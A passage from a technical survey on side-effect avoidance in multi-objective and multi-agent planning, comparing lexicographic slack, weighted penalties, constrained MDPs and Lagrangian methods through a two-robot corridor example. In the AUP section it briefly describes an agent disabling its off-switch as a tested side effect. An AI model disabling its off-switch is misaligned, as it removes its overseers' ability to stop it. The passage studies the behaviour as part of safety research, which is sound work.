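Pineda and colleagues also proposed a different way to use slack, which Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, describe and extend. Instead of limiting every action, it limits the expected loss over the whole run, measured from the starting state $s_0$:

$$\min_{\pi} V_N^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^*(s_0) - V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \le \delta$$

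Here $V_1^*(s_0)$ is the best possible task value. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 2$, waiting loses 0.81 of task value and the detour loses 1.59. Both losses are below $\delta$, so both options are acceptable and the penalty falls to 0.

According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda's group showed that LVI can return a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one within the slack. In the corridor example with a slack of 2, LVI sends robot 1 through at once whatever the penalty, while the limit on the whole run lets the robot avoid the penalty entirely. Raising the penalty for a blocked corridor from 10 to 10,000 therefore makes the gap between the two methods a thousand times as large.

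The new problem is a constrained MDP, in which an agent optimises one objective while keeping another within a bound. Pineda and colleagues first solve the task to find its best value, then subtract the slack from that value to get the bound, and finally minimise the penalty subject to that bound. Both optimisations are linear programs, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Their unknowns are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The total task reward and the total penalty are weighted sums of these numbers, so the slack adds only one more linear condition.

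The best policy may have to choose at random. If there is no discounting and robot 1 has a slack of half a step, it can toss a coin and wait only on heads. It then takes 4.5 steps on average and its expected penalty is 5, whereas the best deterministic policy is to go at once, which incurs a penalty of 10. Miura and colleagues use a similar example, with two routes and a slack of 0.3, to show that LVI cannot always find the optimum because it returns only deterministic policies. An operator may still prefer a deterministic policy because it is easier to interpret, but finding the best one is NP-hard.

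The bound is also weaker than LVI's because it limits only the average loss from the starting state. With a slack of half a step, a robot could arrive 50 steps late in one run out of a hundred. A bound on every state, like LVI's, would not allow this, because the robot's expected loss would be far above the slack once the long delay had begun.

On the other hand, the limit on the whole run guarantees that the robot finishes under two conditions. Miura and colleagues prove that some optimal policy reaches the goal with certainty if at least one policy does so and every policy that might never arrive has an infinite task cost. The second condition holds for two robots when every step has a task cost of 1, without discounting. The penalty need not be infinite for policies that might never arrive, so it can be zero for a robot that stands still.

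The exact method's practical advantage over LVI depends on the problem. Miura and colleagues compared the two on a simulated racing car, a search for a survivor and a hybrid vehicle's route. They set LVI's local slack directly instead of deriving it from $\delta$, which gave LVI more freedom than its guarantee permits. In the search problem, LVI's results jumped as the slack grew, while the exact method traded time for fuel in finer steps. On one racetrack, LVI failed to give up any time for the lower objectives, though this made no significant difference to them. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, but LVI's fluctuated more.

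The exact method's main drawback is that its linear program covers every state. Miura and colleagues avoid this with heuristic search, which uses estimates of the remaining cost to explore only the states that might matter. On the open racetrack with the smallest slack they tried, the linear program took 362 seconds and covered 74,636 states, while their simplest search took 23 seconds and generated 3,766. The linear program solved none of the larger rescue problems within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the search methods solved most of them.

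### Choosing the slack

Someone still has to pick a value for $\delta$. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, give a method for one agent that calculates it from the task and a known penalty:

1. Solve the task and record its best value from the starting state.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
3. Solve the task again with the remaining actions.
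4. Set the slack to the difference between the two values, or to infinity if the agent can no longer complete the task.

If robot 2 is certain to go at once, the method disables that action for robot 1. The best remaining plan takes 5 steps instead of 4, so the slack is 1. The method provably finds the smallest slack with which the agent can avoid side effects altogether. A policy without side effects can use only the actions left after the second step. The third step finds the best such policy, and any smaller slack would rule it out.

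The method applies only to avoidable side effects, meaning that at least one policy completes the task without causing them. If every path to the goal crosses a rug, disabling the harmful actions leaves no path, and the method returns infinity. An infinite slack would let the robot abandon its task to keep the rug clean, so the user has to choose a finite one. In their tests with unavoidable side effects, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because most of the slacks they had calculated for avoidable ones were no larger. But the slack needed to avoid harm entirely in one set of problems is weak evidence of how much delay is worth accepting to reduce harm partially in another.

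Even when harm is avoidable, the smallest slack that eliminates it may sacrifice too much task value. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that must give up half its task value to avoid all side effects, but only a quarter to reduce the expected penalty to 3. The method would set the slack at half, because it does not compare the additional loss of task value with the 3 units of penalty it removes. If the user will not tolerate that loss, they again have to set the slack by hand.

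In box-pushing tests, the researchers varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the average task cost changed little. With some kinds of human feedback, however, more slack made no difference because the agent had not learned enough about the harm to identify which actions to avoid.

The calculated slack is a loss over the whole run, but LVI's local rule limits the loss from each action. In the corridor at $\gamma = 0.95$, the method returns 0.81, which LVI converts into a local slack of 0.04. LVI then removes the wait that the slack was meant to permit. The same happens in any task that ends, unless avoiding harm loses no task reward. The discounted losses of a harmless policy's actions must add up to at least $\delta$, which is impossible in a finite number of steps if each loss is at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$. *A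 Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* uses both formulas with $\gamma = 0.95$ and still reports large reductions in side effects. Either the agents could avoid much of the harm with almost no loss of task reward, or the solver, a lexicographic version of the search algorithm LAO*, applied the slack less strictly than the formula requires.

Harm is harder to rule out in a team, because going at once is harmful only if both robots do it. If only harmful combinations of actions are disabled, the team needs a slack of 1, since one robot can wait while the other goes. A robot that must disable every action that might cause harm, without knowing its partner's choice, can only take the detour and needs a slack of 2 for itself alone.

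### Robots that never finish

LVI requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, a robot can use Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience. In lexicographic versions, the agent learns Q-values for each objective and filters its actions with a threshold or a local slack that is the same in every state. Tercan and Prabhu show that such an agent may fail to reach its goal.

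In their smallest maze, the goal is two cells above the start, and the cell between them carries a high penalty. The direct route takes 2 steps, and a detour around the bad cell takes 4. The agent earns a reward $R$ for entering the goal and nothing elsewhere. Setting off on the detour lowers its task value from $\gamma R$ to $\gamma^3 R$, so the agent will consider it only if

$$\eta \ge \gamma R - \gamma^3 R = R\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$$

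At the end of the detour, the agent is next to the goal. Entering it is worth $R$, while walking into the wall and entering one step later is worth $\gamma R$. To make sure that the agent enters, the filter has to remove the wall, which requires

$$\eta < R - \gamma R = R(1-\gamma)$$

The local slack can allow the detour and prevent the agent from walking into the wall only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, but designers normally choose values close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the detour requires a slack of at least $0.093R$, while a slack of $0.05R$ or more lets the agent walk into the wall. The wall carries no penalty, so the lower objective gives the agent no reason to stop. Every Q-value assumes that the agent will act optimally for the task from the next step on, but after each collision it faces the same choice and walks into the wall again.

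Thresholds fail differently in the same maze. With discounting, only the final step can reach a threshold equal to the full reward, so before that step the agent ignores the penalty and takes the direct route. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold, including those that delay arrival forever.

Tercan and Prabhu trace the problem to cases where the task has an end but the lower-priority objective gives no incentive to reach it. A side-effect penalty is such an objective, since a robot that stands still outside the corridor blocks nobody. Without discounting, each wait delays robot 1 by one step, so any local slack that allows the first wait allows all the later ones. If other robots keep using the corridor, waiting forever is the surest way to avoid the penalty. LVI's small $\eta$ prevents endless waiting, but only by forbidding the first wait too. A limit that applies to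 the whole run can allow one wait and forbid the rest.

The local rule can also use slack to avoid the wrong harms. In a longer maze, four rows of bad tiles lie between the start and the goal. The first and last rows each carry a penalty of 5, the middle two each carry a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A sensible compromise would be to avoid the two worse rows and cross the others. But because of discounting, a detour near the goal loses more task value than an equally long one further away. A local slack large enough to avoid the last row is therefore more than enough to avoid the milder rows before it, so the agent avoids those too. With a limit of four extra steps on the whole run and no discounting, the agent would do best to avoid only the two worse rows, leaving a penalty of 8.

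Tercan and Prabhu tried to fix Q-learning by evaluating the agent's actual behaviour instead of ideal future behaviour, but the policy kept oscillating. They had more success with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly. For each objective, the method calculates the gradient, the direction of change that improves that objective fastest. It then takes the highest-priority objective still below its threshold and adjusts that objective's gradient so that the update should not harm the objectives above it. In a maze of the kind where Q-learning fails, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where the first objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 did.

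### Solvers of 2025

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further for robots with continuous actions, such as moving any distance in any direction. The method considers only updates that, to a first approximation, make no higher objective worse, and looks for the one closest to the lowest objective's gradient. It needs no tuned thresholds. To keep training from neglecting the higher objectives, it randomly chooses how many of them to include in each update. The researchers tested it on a simulated agent that had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million training steps, the agent trained with the new method met all three objectives, while those trained with Tercan and Prabhu's method and another earlier method failed to avoid the obstacle.

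That test put safety first and the task last, the opposite of the order in the MASE-MDP. By default, the method allows no loss on higher-priority objectives, so with the task first, its target would be the same as with a slack of 0. The designer can permit a small loss, but this allowance applies to each training update, so it does not limit the total loss.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) returns to planning with known probabilities and a strict order. Its version of LVI accepts objectives that count only the worst single step of a run, which suits harms where one serious incident matters more than many small ones. The state must then include the worst cost so far, because the effect of the next step depends on it. Robots can fail to finish here too. Once a robot has incurred a cost of 10, further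 steps that cost 10 or less add nothing to that objective, so it can go round in circles indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues solve this by planning for a fixed number of steps and requiring the robot to reach the goal within them. With a limit of six steps in the corridor example, robot 1 could wait up to twice or take the detour.

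## The case for one combined reward

Because slack keeps the task reward and the penalty apart, a designer needs extra rules: a limit on each action or on the whole run, and precautions against robots that never arrive. A simpler design subtracts the penalty from the task reward, with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ as the exchange rate between them:

$$R_\lambda(s,a) = R_1(s,a) - \lambda R_N(s,a)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the number of extra steps the designer would accept to avoid one unit of penalty. In the corridor, the team scores $-8 - 10\lambda$ if both robots go at once and $-9$ if one of them waits. Waiting is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1, because it adds one step and avoids 10 units of penalty. If the robots can't wait and the only alternative is for one of them to take a 40-step detour, the team needs 44 steps instead of 8, so the threshold rises to $36/10 = 3.6$. With a weight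 of 1, the team would therefore choose waiting over going at once, but would not choose the detour.

### Trade-offs and algorithms

By choosing the penalty's weight $\lambda$, a designer can set any exchange rate between the task reward and the penalty, from $\lambda = 0$, which gives the task-only policies, to weights so large that the task hardly matters. With a positive weight, the best plan is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan improves the task reward or the penalty without worsening the other. If another plan did, it would have a higher weighted score, so the first plan would not be the best.

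As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, combining rewards with fixed weights also turns a problem with several objectives into a standard MDP, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Value iteration and Q-learning then work without modification. This helps explain why weighted sums are, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by far the most popular way of combining objectives in MDPs. The gain is smaller for a team of robots because the penalty still depends on what all of them do. The combined problem therefore doesn't split into one problem per robot, and it remains NP-complete under the independence conditions described earlier.

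Without discounting, a combined reward also removes the incentive to wait forever. Every step lowers the score by at least 1, whatever the penalty, so a run that never ends scores minus infinity. A large penalty weight can restore this incentive if rewards are discounted. At $\gamma = 0.95$, never arriving gives only 16.3 less task reward than the direct route. If the robot had to incur a penalty of 10 on its first step to reach the counter, any weight above about 1.6 would make standing still the better choice.

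### The argument from expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the classic argument for using a single number. They imposed four axioms on preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The fourth axiom is continuity, which a strict task-first order violates. Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a utility such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility.

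Shakerinava and colleagues extend this kind of result to sequences of events. They add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events do not affect preferences about future ones. The utility of a sequence then equals a reward for the first event plus a multiple of the utility of the remaining events, much like the return in an MDP.

A limit on average task loss fits the theory even less well than a strict order, because it also violates independence. Suppose robot 2 goes at once and robot 1 may lose at most half a step on average. Always waiting exceeds the limit, so going at once is preferable. But choosing between them by a fair coin toss stays within the limit and halves the expected penalty, so it is preferable to going at once. This violates independence, because replacing half of an option with something worse should never improve it. Shakerinava and colleagues cite earlier work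 showing that constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity.

The theorem does not require the single number to be $R_1 - \lambda R_N$. A designer who uses a fixed weight $\lambda$ also assumes that every unit of penalty matters equally, however many have already accumulated. If people can tolerate a corridor blocked for one minute but have to abandon their work after ten, the designer must make $R_N$ reflect this or choose a different utility function.

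### Counting what others lose

A weighted reward still needs something to weigh. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use the prospects of other agents. When the acting agent finishes and leaves the world in state $s'$, it receives an additional reward based on what others can expect to achieve from there:

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

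Only the first term applies on all earlier steps. Each $V$ is a possible value function for whoever acts next, and $P(V)$ is the probability that it is the right one. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are called caring coefficients. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2$ has the same role as $\lambda$. A designer can also give each of the other agents its own coefficient.

If the agents act at the same time, the acting agent instead receives a share of the others' expected rewards at every step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this version in a grid world where two agents each had to build a box, but there was only one key to the factory. The second agent followed a fixed policy.

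| Weight on the second agent | What the acting agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| from 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

These thresholds come from the same calculation as in the corridor. Returning the key gives the acting agent a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 90 for the other, so it is worthwhile above a weight of $1/90$, or about 0.011. Letting the other agent go first gives the acting agent a loss of 8 and prevents a loss of 8 for the other, so the second threshold is 1. Above that weight, the agent takes on the other's loss without reducing the total.

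Larger weights can lead the acting agent to take drastic measures. In another example, one agent loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden. With a weight of 1 on that loss, the acting agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

The additional reward also encourages the agent to help others, which goes beyond avoiding side effects. One variant therefore gives no credit for raising anyone's prospects above their initial level. In a test where agents had to leave a doll somewhere for the next agent, the original reward led the agent to move the doll closer to most of the others. With the variant, the agent left the doll in place because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

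An agent might also avoid finishing to escape a negative final term. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that, without discounting, this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. They leave open where realistic value functions would come from, and note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Choosing the coefficients to correct for this raises the problem of incomparable units again. Rustagi and Saisubramanian later used the considerate reward as an experimental baseline.

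### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not require a list of harms or a model of other agents. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reason that breaking things usually changes how well an agent could pursue goals other than its present one. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random, and the agent learns a Q-function $Q_i$ for each. It then optimises

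$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The numerator measures how much an action changes the agent's prospects on the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The denominator removes the effect of their scale. Increases count as well as decreases because an agent that disables its off-switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal.

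Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids. The possible side effects were permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet. An AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model achieved the best outcome on all five grids. An ordinary Q-learning agent did so on two. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach, did so on three. An AUP agent that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because comparing one action with one step of inaction misses most of a delayed effect. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

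The reward for reaching the goal was 1. Reaching it ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty was also 1 and the agent's net reward was $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Turner and colleagues also prove that multiplying the task reward by a constant requires multiplying $\lambda$ by the same constant to keep the behaviour unchanged. A value of $\lambda$ from another project can therefore be reused only if the task rewards have the same scale.

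*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die around the agent. The paper uses a single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, and measures side effects by how much the agent disturbs the green cells. In the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward that the same learning algorithm earned without a penalty, and caused 39% of the side effects. Results varied across the other tasks. In one, AUP removed only a quarter of the side effects, and in another it removed 37% but earned less reward. By default, the penalty's weight rose to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. In a different setting, *RLVP* (2026) found that training on a penalty with no reward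 for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

These experiments show that a weighted penalty can greatly reduce harm with little loss in task performance. AUP's penalty is poorly suited to the corridor, though, because it measures changes in the robot's own options and leaves out the people who can't get in. A robot can go on to other places equally well whether or not a second robot is beside it in the corridor, so it gets about the same AUP penalty for going through in both cases.

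### Finding the weight

Lindner and colleagues point out that the range of useful weights can be very narrow, so trial and error can miss it. If the useful weights lie between 0.11 and 0.14, a designer who tries 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 will see the agent go from doing nothing to causing harm, with no acceptable behaviour in between.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's fixed weight with one that changes after every action:

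$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after action $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. If both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are 0.1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one action in ten is harmful.

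The method requires a baseline action that is harmless in every state, such as doing nothing. Overman and Bayati show that above some weight $\bar\lambda$ the agent always chooses this baseline. They calculate $\bar\lambda$ as the largest ratio of an action's advantage over the baseline to its penalty, the same kind of ratio that gave 0.1 and 3.6 in the corridor. The average harm over the first $n$ actions is then at most

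$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

With $\bar\lambda = 3.6$, a starting weight of 0 and $\eta = 0.1$, the excess over $\alpha$ is at most 0.037 after a thousand actions. The bound holds for any sequence of states.

One experiment compared this method with a fixed weight on a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and an agent caused harm by entering an occupied cell. The overall rates of harmful steps were similar, at 22.9% for the calibrated weight and 22.5% for a fixed weight of 0.2, but the calibrated agent earned a total reward of 70 and the other 62. The fixed weight was too permissive in summer and too cautious in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, the calibrated agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19), when it visited 36 cells instead of 19.

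The designer must now choose an acceptable rate of harm, so a limit on side effects has in effect replaced the exchange rate. The guarantee also depends on observing the harm after each action, although bounded delays and random errors in observation weaken it only slightly. Overman and Bayati caution that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Even finding a harmless baseline for the robots takes some care. Waiting does not qualify, since both robots might wait.

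### A small weight in place of a ranking

In a fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, a small enough weight on the penalty produces the same choice as a strict task-first order, provided that discounting or a fixed number of steps keeps all values finite. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any given weight.

Let $g$ be the gap between the best task value and the next-best one among these policies, and $b$ the difference between their highest and lowest expected penalties. Let $\pi$ be the strict task-first choice, which has the lowest penalty among the policies with the best task value, and let $\pi'$ be any policy with a lower task value. The difference between their weighted scores is

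$$\big(V_1^{\pi} - V_1^{\pi'}\big) - \lambda\big(V_N^{\pi} - V_N^{\pi'}\big) \;\ge\; g - \lambda b$$

This is positive whenever $\lambda < g/b$, so no policy with a lower task value can maximise the weighted reward. Policies that tie for the best task value differ only in their penalties, so the one with the lowest penalty has the highest weighted reward. If $g$ or $b$ does not exist or is zero, any positive weight works.

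In the corridor, $g = 1$ and $b = 10$, which gives the threshold of 0.1 again. But the safe range changes with the problem:

- If the only alternative is the 40-step detour, any weight below 3.6 works.
- If the penalty is 10,000 instead of 10, the weight must be below 0.0001.
- If waiting takes only a thousandth of a step longer, the weight must also be below 0.0001.
- If the trip takes 50 steps, the corridor is at the start and $\gamma = 0.95$, the extra step at the end costs only $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.077, so the weight must be below about 0.008.

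A designer who knew $g$ and $b$ would already have solved much of the problem. If the designer chooses an extremely small weight to be safe, agents that learn from experience may fail to detect the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, a penalty of 10 changes the score by 0.001, which errors in the learned values can easily hide.

The argument also fails when the choices are continuous. Suppose a robot can wait for any fraction $x$ of a step, which reduces the penalty from 10 to $10(1-\sqrt{x})$. For weights $\lambda$ up to 0.2, the best wait is $x = 25\lambda^2$. This approaches zero as the weight shrinks but is positive for every positive weight, while a strict task-first order permits no wait.

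*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) ranks the protection of others above the agent's own objective. It likewise holds that a separate result is needed to show when a penalty can replace this ranking.

### Slacks that call for a coin toss

A similar substitution is not possible for every slack. With a slack of half a step, the best plan is the fair coin toss described earlier, in which robot 1 waits only on heads. Under the combined reward, going at once every time scores highest when the weight is below 0.1, and always having one robot wait scores highest when it is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, both plans score −9, and so does every random mix of them. Maximising the combined reward therefore doesn't distinguish a fair coin from one that lands on heads 90% of the time, which would break the limit.

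*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the idea that a suitable weight will solve constrained problems the "scalarization fallacy". Some constrained problems have only random optimal policies, whereas an MDP with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which solving the weighted problem need not solve the constrained one. The need for randomness comes from the slack. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that randomness brings no benefit under a strict order if every objective has a finite expected value under every policy.

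Weights can still help to find the mix. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) solves constrained problems by solving weighted ones, which works because every random policy is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), mixing a few deterministic policies is enough even if the user's preferences are not a weighted sum, as long as lowering any one cost is always an improvement. With two objectives, the best policy mixes at most two Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

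If an operator insists on deterministic plans, weights can miss useful compromises. Suppose the team's fastest plan has a penalty of 10, a plan one step slower has a penalty of 6, and a plan two steps slower has no penalty. The middle plan beats the fastest only if $\lambda$ is above 0.25, and it beats the slowest only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.17. No weight selects it, but a slack of 1 does. If randomization were allowed, a coin toss between the other two plans would also lose one step on average, with an expected penalty of 5.

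### Preferences that no single reward represents

The small-weight argument chooses the weight after the problem is fixed, but expected utility theory requires a single utility function that ranks every possible lottery before anyone knows which ones the agent will face. No such function exists for a strict order. For example, a weight of 0.05 reproduces the task-first choice in the original corridor. But if the team could avoid the penalty of 10 by accepting a 1% chance of losing a step, the combined reward would be higher if it did, because the weighted penalty would fall by 0.5 and the expected task reward by only 0.01. Under a strict task-first order, the team would still refuse.

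Without continuity, Hausner's theorem replaces the single utility number with an ordered list, but it does not determine how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, identify a condition under which two numbers are both necessary and sufficient. They assume one critically unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$ such that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than any lottery without it. Among safe outcomes, all four of the usual axioms hold. The utility of an outcome $o$ is then

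$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\; u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe} \\ (-1,\; 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is as bad as } o^\dagger \end{cases}$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary utility function. The expected value of the first number is the probability of safety minus 1. An agent therefore compares options by their probability of safety and considers ordinary utility only when those probabilities are equal. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a high reward to reduce its risk, but goes for the reward from another starting point where both directions are equally safe.

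Giving up continuity does little harm to planning. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, a strict lexicographic MDP still has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. A constrained MDP may have no such policy.

This result gives only limited support to ranking the task first. The theorem's infinitely bad outcome is a safety failure, so its ordering puts safety above everything else. Hausner's theorem would also permit the reverse, with any expected delay worse than any amount of harm, but few designers would want this. By allowing slack, they accept some loss of task value in exchange for less harm. A limit on average loss does not satisfy independence, so Hausner's theorem does not cover it. Shakerinava and colleagues write that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which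 may be less common in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

### Choosing a weight or a slack

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies slack to the value of a whole policy, like the limit on the whole run described earlier. Four versions of the corridor show how the two approaches differ under this definition. In each, one robot can avoid the penalty by losing the stated number of steps.

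| Penalty if both go at once | Steps lost to avoid it | Threshold weight | Team's choice with a weight of 0.5 | Team's choice with a slack of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | avoids the penalty | avoids the penalty |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | accepts the penalty | avoids the penalty |
| 10 | 36 | 3.6 | accepts the penalty | accepts the penalty |
| 10,000 | 36 | 0.0036 | avoids the penalty | accepts the penalty |

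The second row shows a weakness of slack. A team with a slack of 1 will give up a whole step to remove any penalty, even one of 0.001, because task value only breaks ties among policies within the slack. A weight prevents this waste by limiting how much task value the team gives up for each unit of penalty avoided.

In the last row, the weight leads the team to take 36 extra steps, while the slack leaves a penalty of 10,000 in place. If 10,000 is an accurate measure of the harm, the weight gives the better result. If someone entered three zeros too many, the slack prevents the error from disrupting deliveries. Slack is therefore easier to defend when designers trust their task model much more than their penalty, and a weight when they have reasonable estimates of both.

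Choosing a slack still involves comparing steps with harm. An operator who allows one lost step but not 36 has decided, without having to look at the penalty first, that avoiding a blocked corridor is not worth 36 steps. A designer can also use both methods, maximising the combined reward subject to a limit on task loss. With a weight of 0.5 and a slack of 1, the team would accept the penalty of 1 in the second row and still refuse the long detour in the last.

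## The case for limiting side effects before pursuing the task

With a slack of 1, the two robots incur even a penalty of 10,000 if avoiding it would take 36 extra steps. A designer who finds that unacceptable can limit the harm instead of the delay. The designer can cap the expected penalty and let the team do its task as well as it can under the cap. A stricter option is to minimize the penalty first and use delivery times only to choose among the least harmful plans.

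### Capping the penalty

If $d$ is the highest expected penalty that the designer will accept, the team's problem is

$$\max_{\pi} V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_N^{\pi}(s_0) \le d$$

Like limiting task loss over a whole run, this is a constrained MDP, but the limit applies to the penalty. It suits designers who can say how much harm is tolerable but not how many extra steps an agent should take to avoid blocking a corridor.

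In the version of the corridor where one robot must take a 40-step detour to avoid the penalty of 10, the detour raises the team's total from 8 steps to 44. A cap of 10 lets both robots go through, while a cap of 0 forces one to take the detour. Under a cap of 5, the best plan is for one robot to toss a coin and take the detour on heads. The team then averages 26 steps and has an expected penalty of 5.

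The Lagrangian method turns the cap into a price:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V_1^{\pi}(s_0) - \lambda\,\big(V_N^{\pi}(s_0) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ has the same role as the weight in a combined reward, but the algorithm sets it instead of the designer. It alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_N^{\pi}(s_0) - d)\big)$$

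The weight on the penalty rises while the penalty exceeds the cap and falls while it is below. Overman and Bayati calibrate their weight on the same principle, updating it after every action. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) recommends the method because each set of hand-picked weights has a different optimal solution, and the algorithm removes the need to search through sets of weights.

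In the corridor example, with a cap of 5 and $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier on the penalty starts at 0 and both robots go through. The penalty exceeds the cap by 5, so the multiplier rises by 0.5 per round. After eight rounds it reaches 4.0, above the threshold of 3.6, and one robot takes the detour. This puts the penalty 5 below the cap, so the multiplier falls to 3.5 and both robots go through again. From then on the team alternates between the two plans, never choosing at random, and the penalty meets the cap only on average over many rounds.

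The penalty weight of 3.6 still gives the right value for the problem. At that weight, both plans give $\mathcal{L} = -26$, which is the task value of the coin toss. This equality between the best value under the cap and the lowest value obtainable by varying the weight is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap. It depends on randomness, because if the team may use only deterministic plans, the best plan under a cap of 5 is the detour, with a value of −44, and the gap is 18.

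*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies, although the original problem is not convex. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for teams whose members each act on their own history of observations. Its proof requires a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set must also be in the set.

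With a cap of 0, the weight on the penalty can only rise, because the penalty can never be below the cap. In the corridor, the weight stops at the first value above 3.6 because the detour is harmless. But if a team learned from experience and caused an occasional accident, the weight would rise after every accident, up to whatever maximum the designer had set, and the team would grow steadily more cautious.

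### SafeDiSTL

A single multiplier on a joint penalty does not show which agent should change its behaviour. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives each agent its own multiplier, which rises after an episode in which that agent falls short of the constraint's threshold. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) keep one multiplier for the team and instead divide the penalty among the agents.

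In one example, three warehouse robots push a large package around an obstacle. One robot needs to push it sideways while the other two keep it moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, the two that were making progress also learn to hold back, and the package gets stuck.

SafeDiSTL expresses the shared requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "the package never touches an obstacle". The logic gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. The total penalty for a run is its worst violation, so the team is penalised only when the violation exceeds its previous maximum, and only by the increase. If the package is 0, 2, 1 and 5 centimetres too close to the obstacle at four successive moments, the penalties are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the worst violation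 of 5.

The method then divides each charge $\Delta c_t$ among the $N$ agents:

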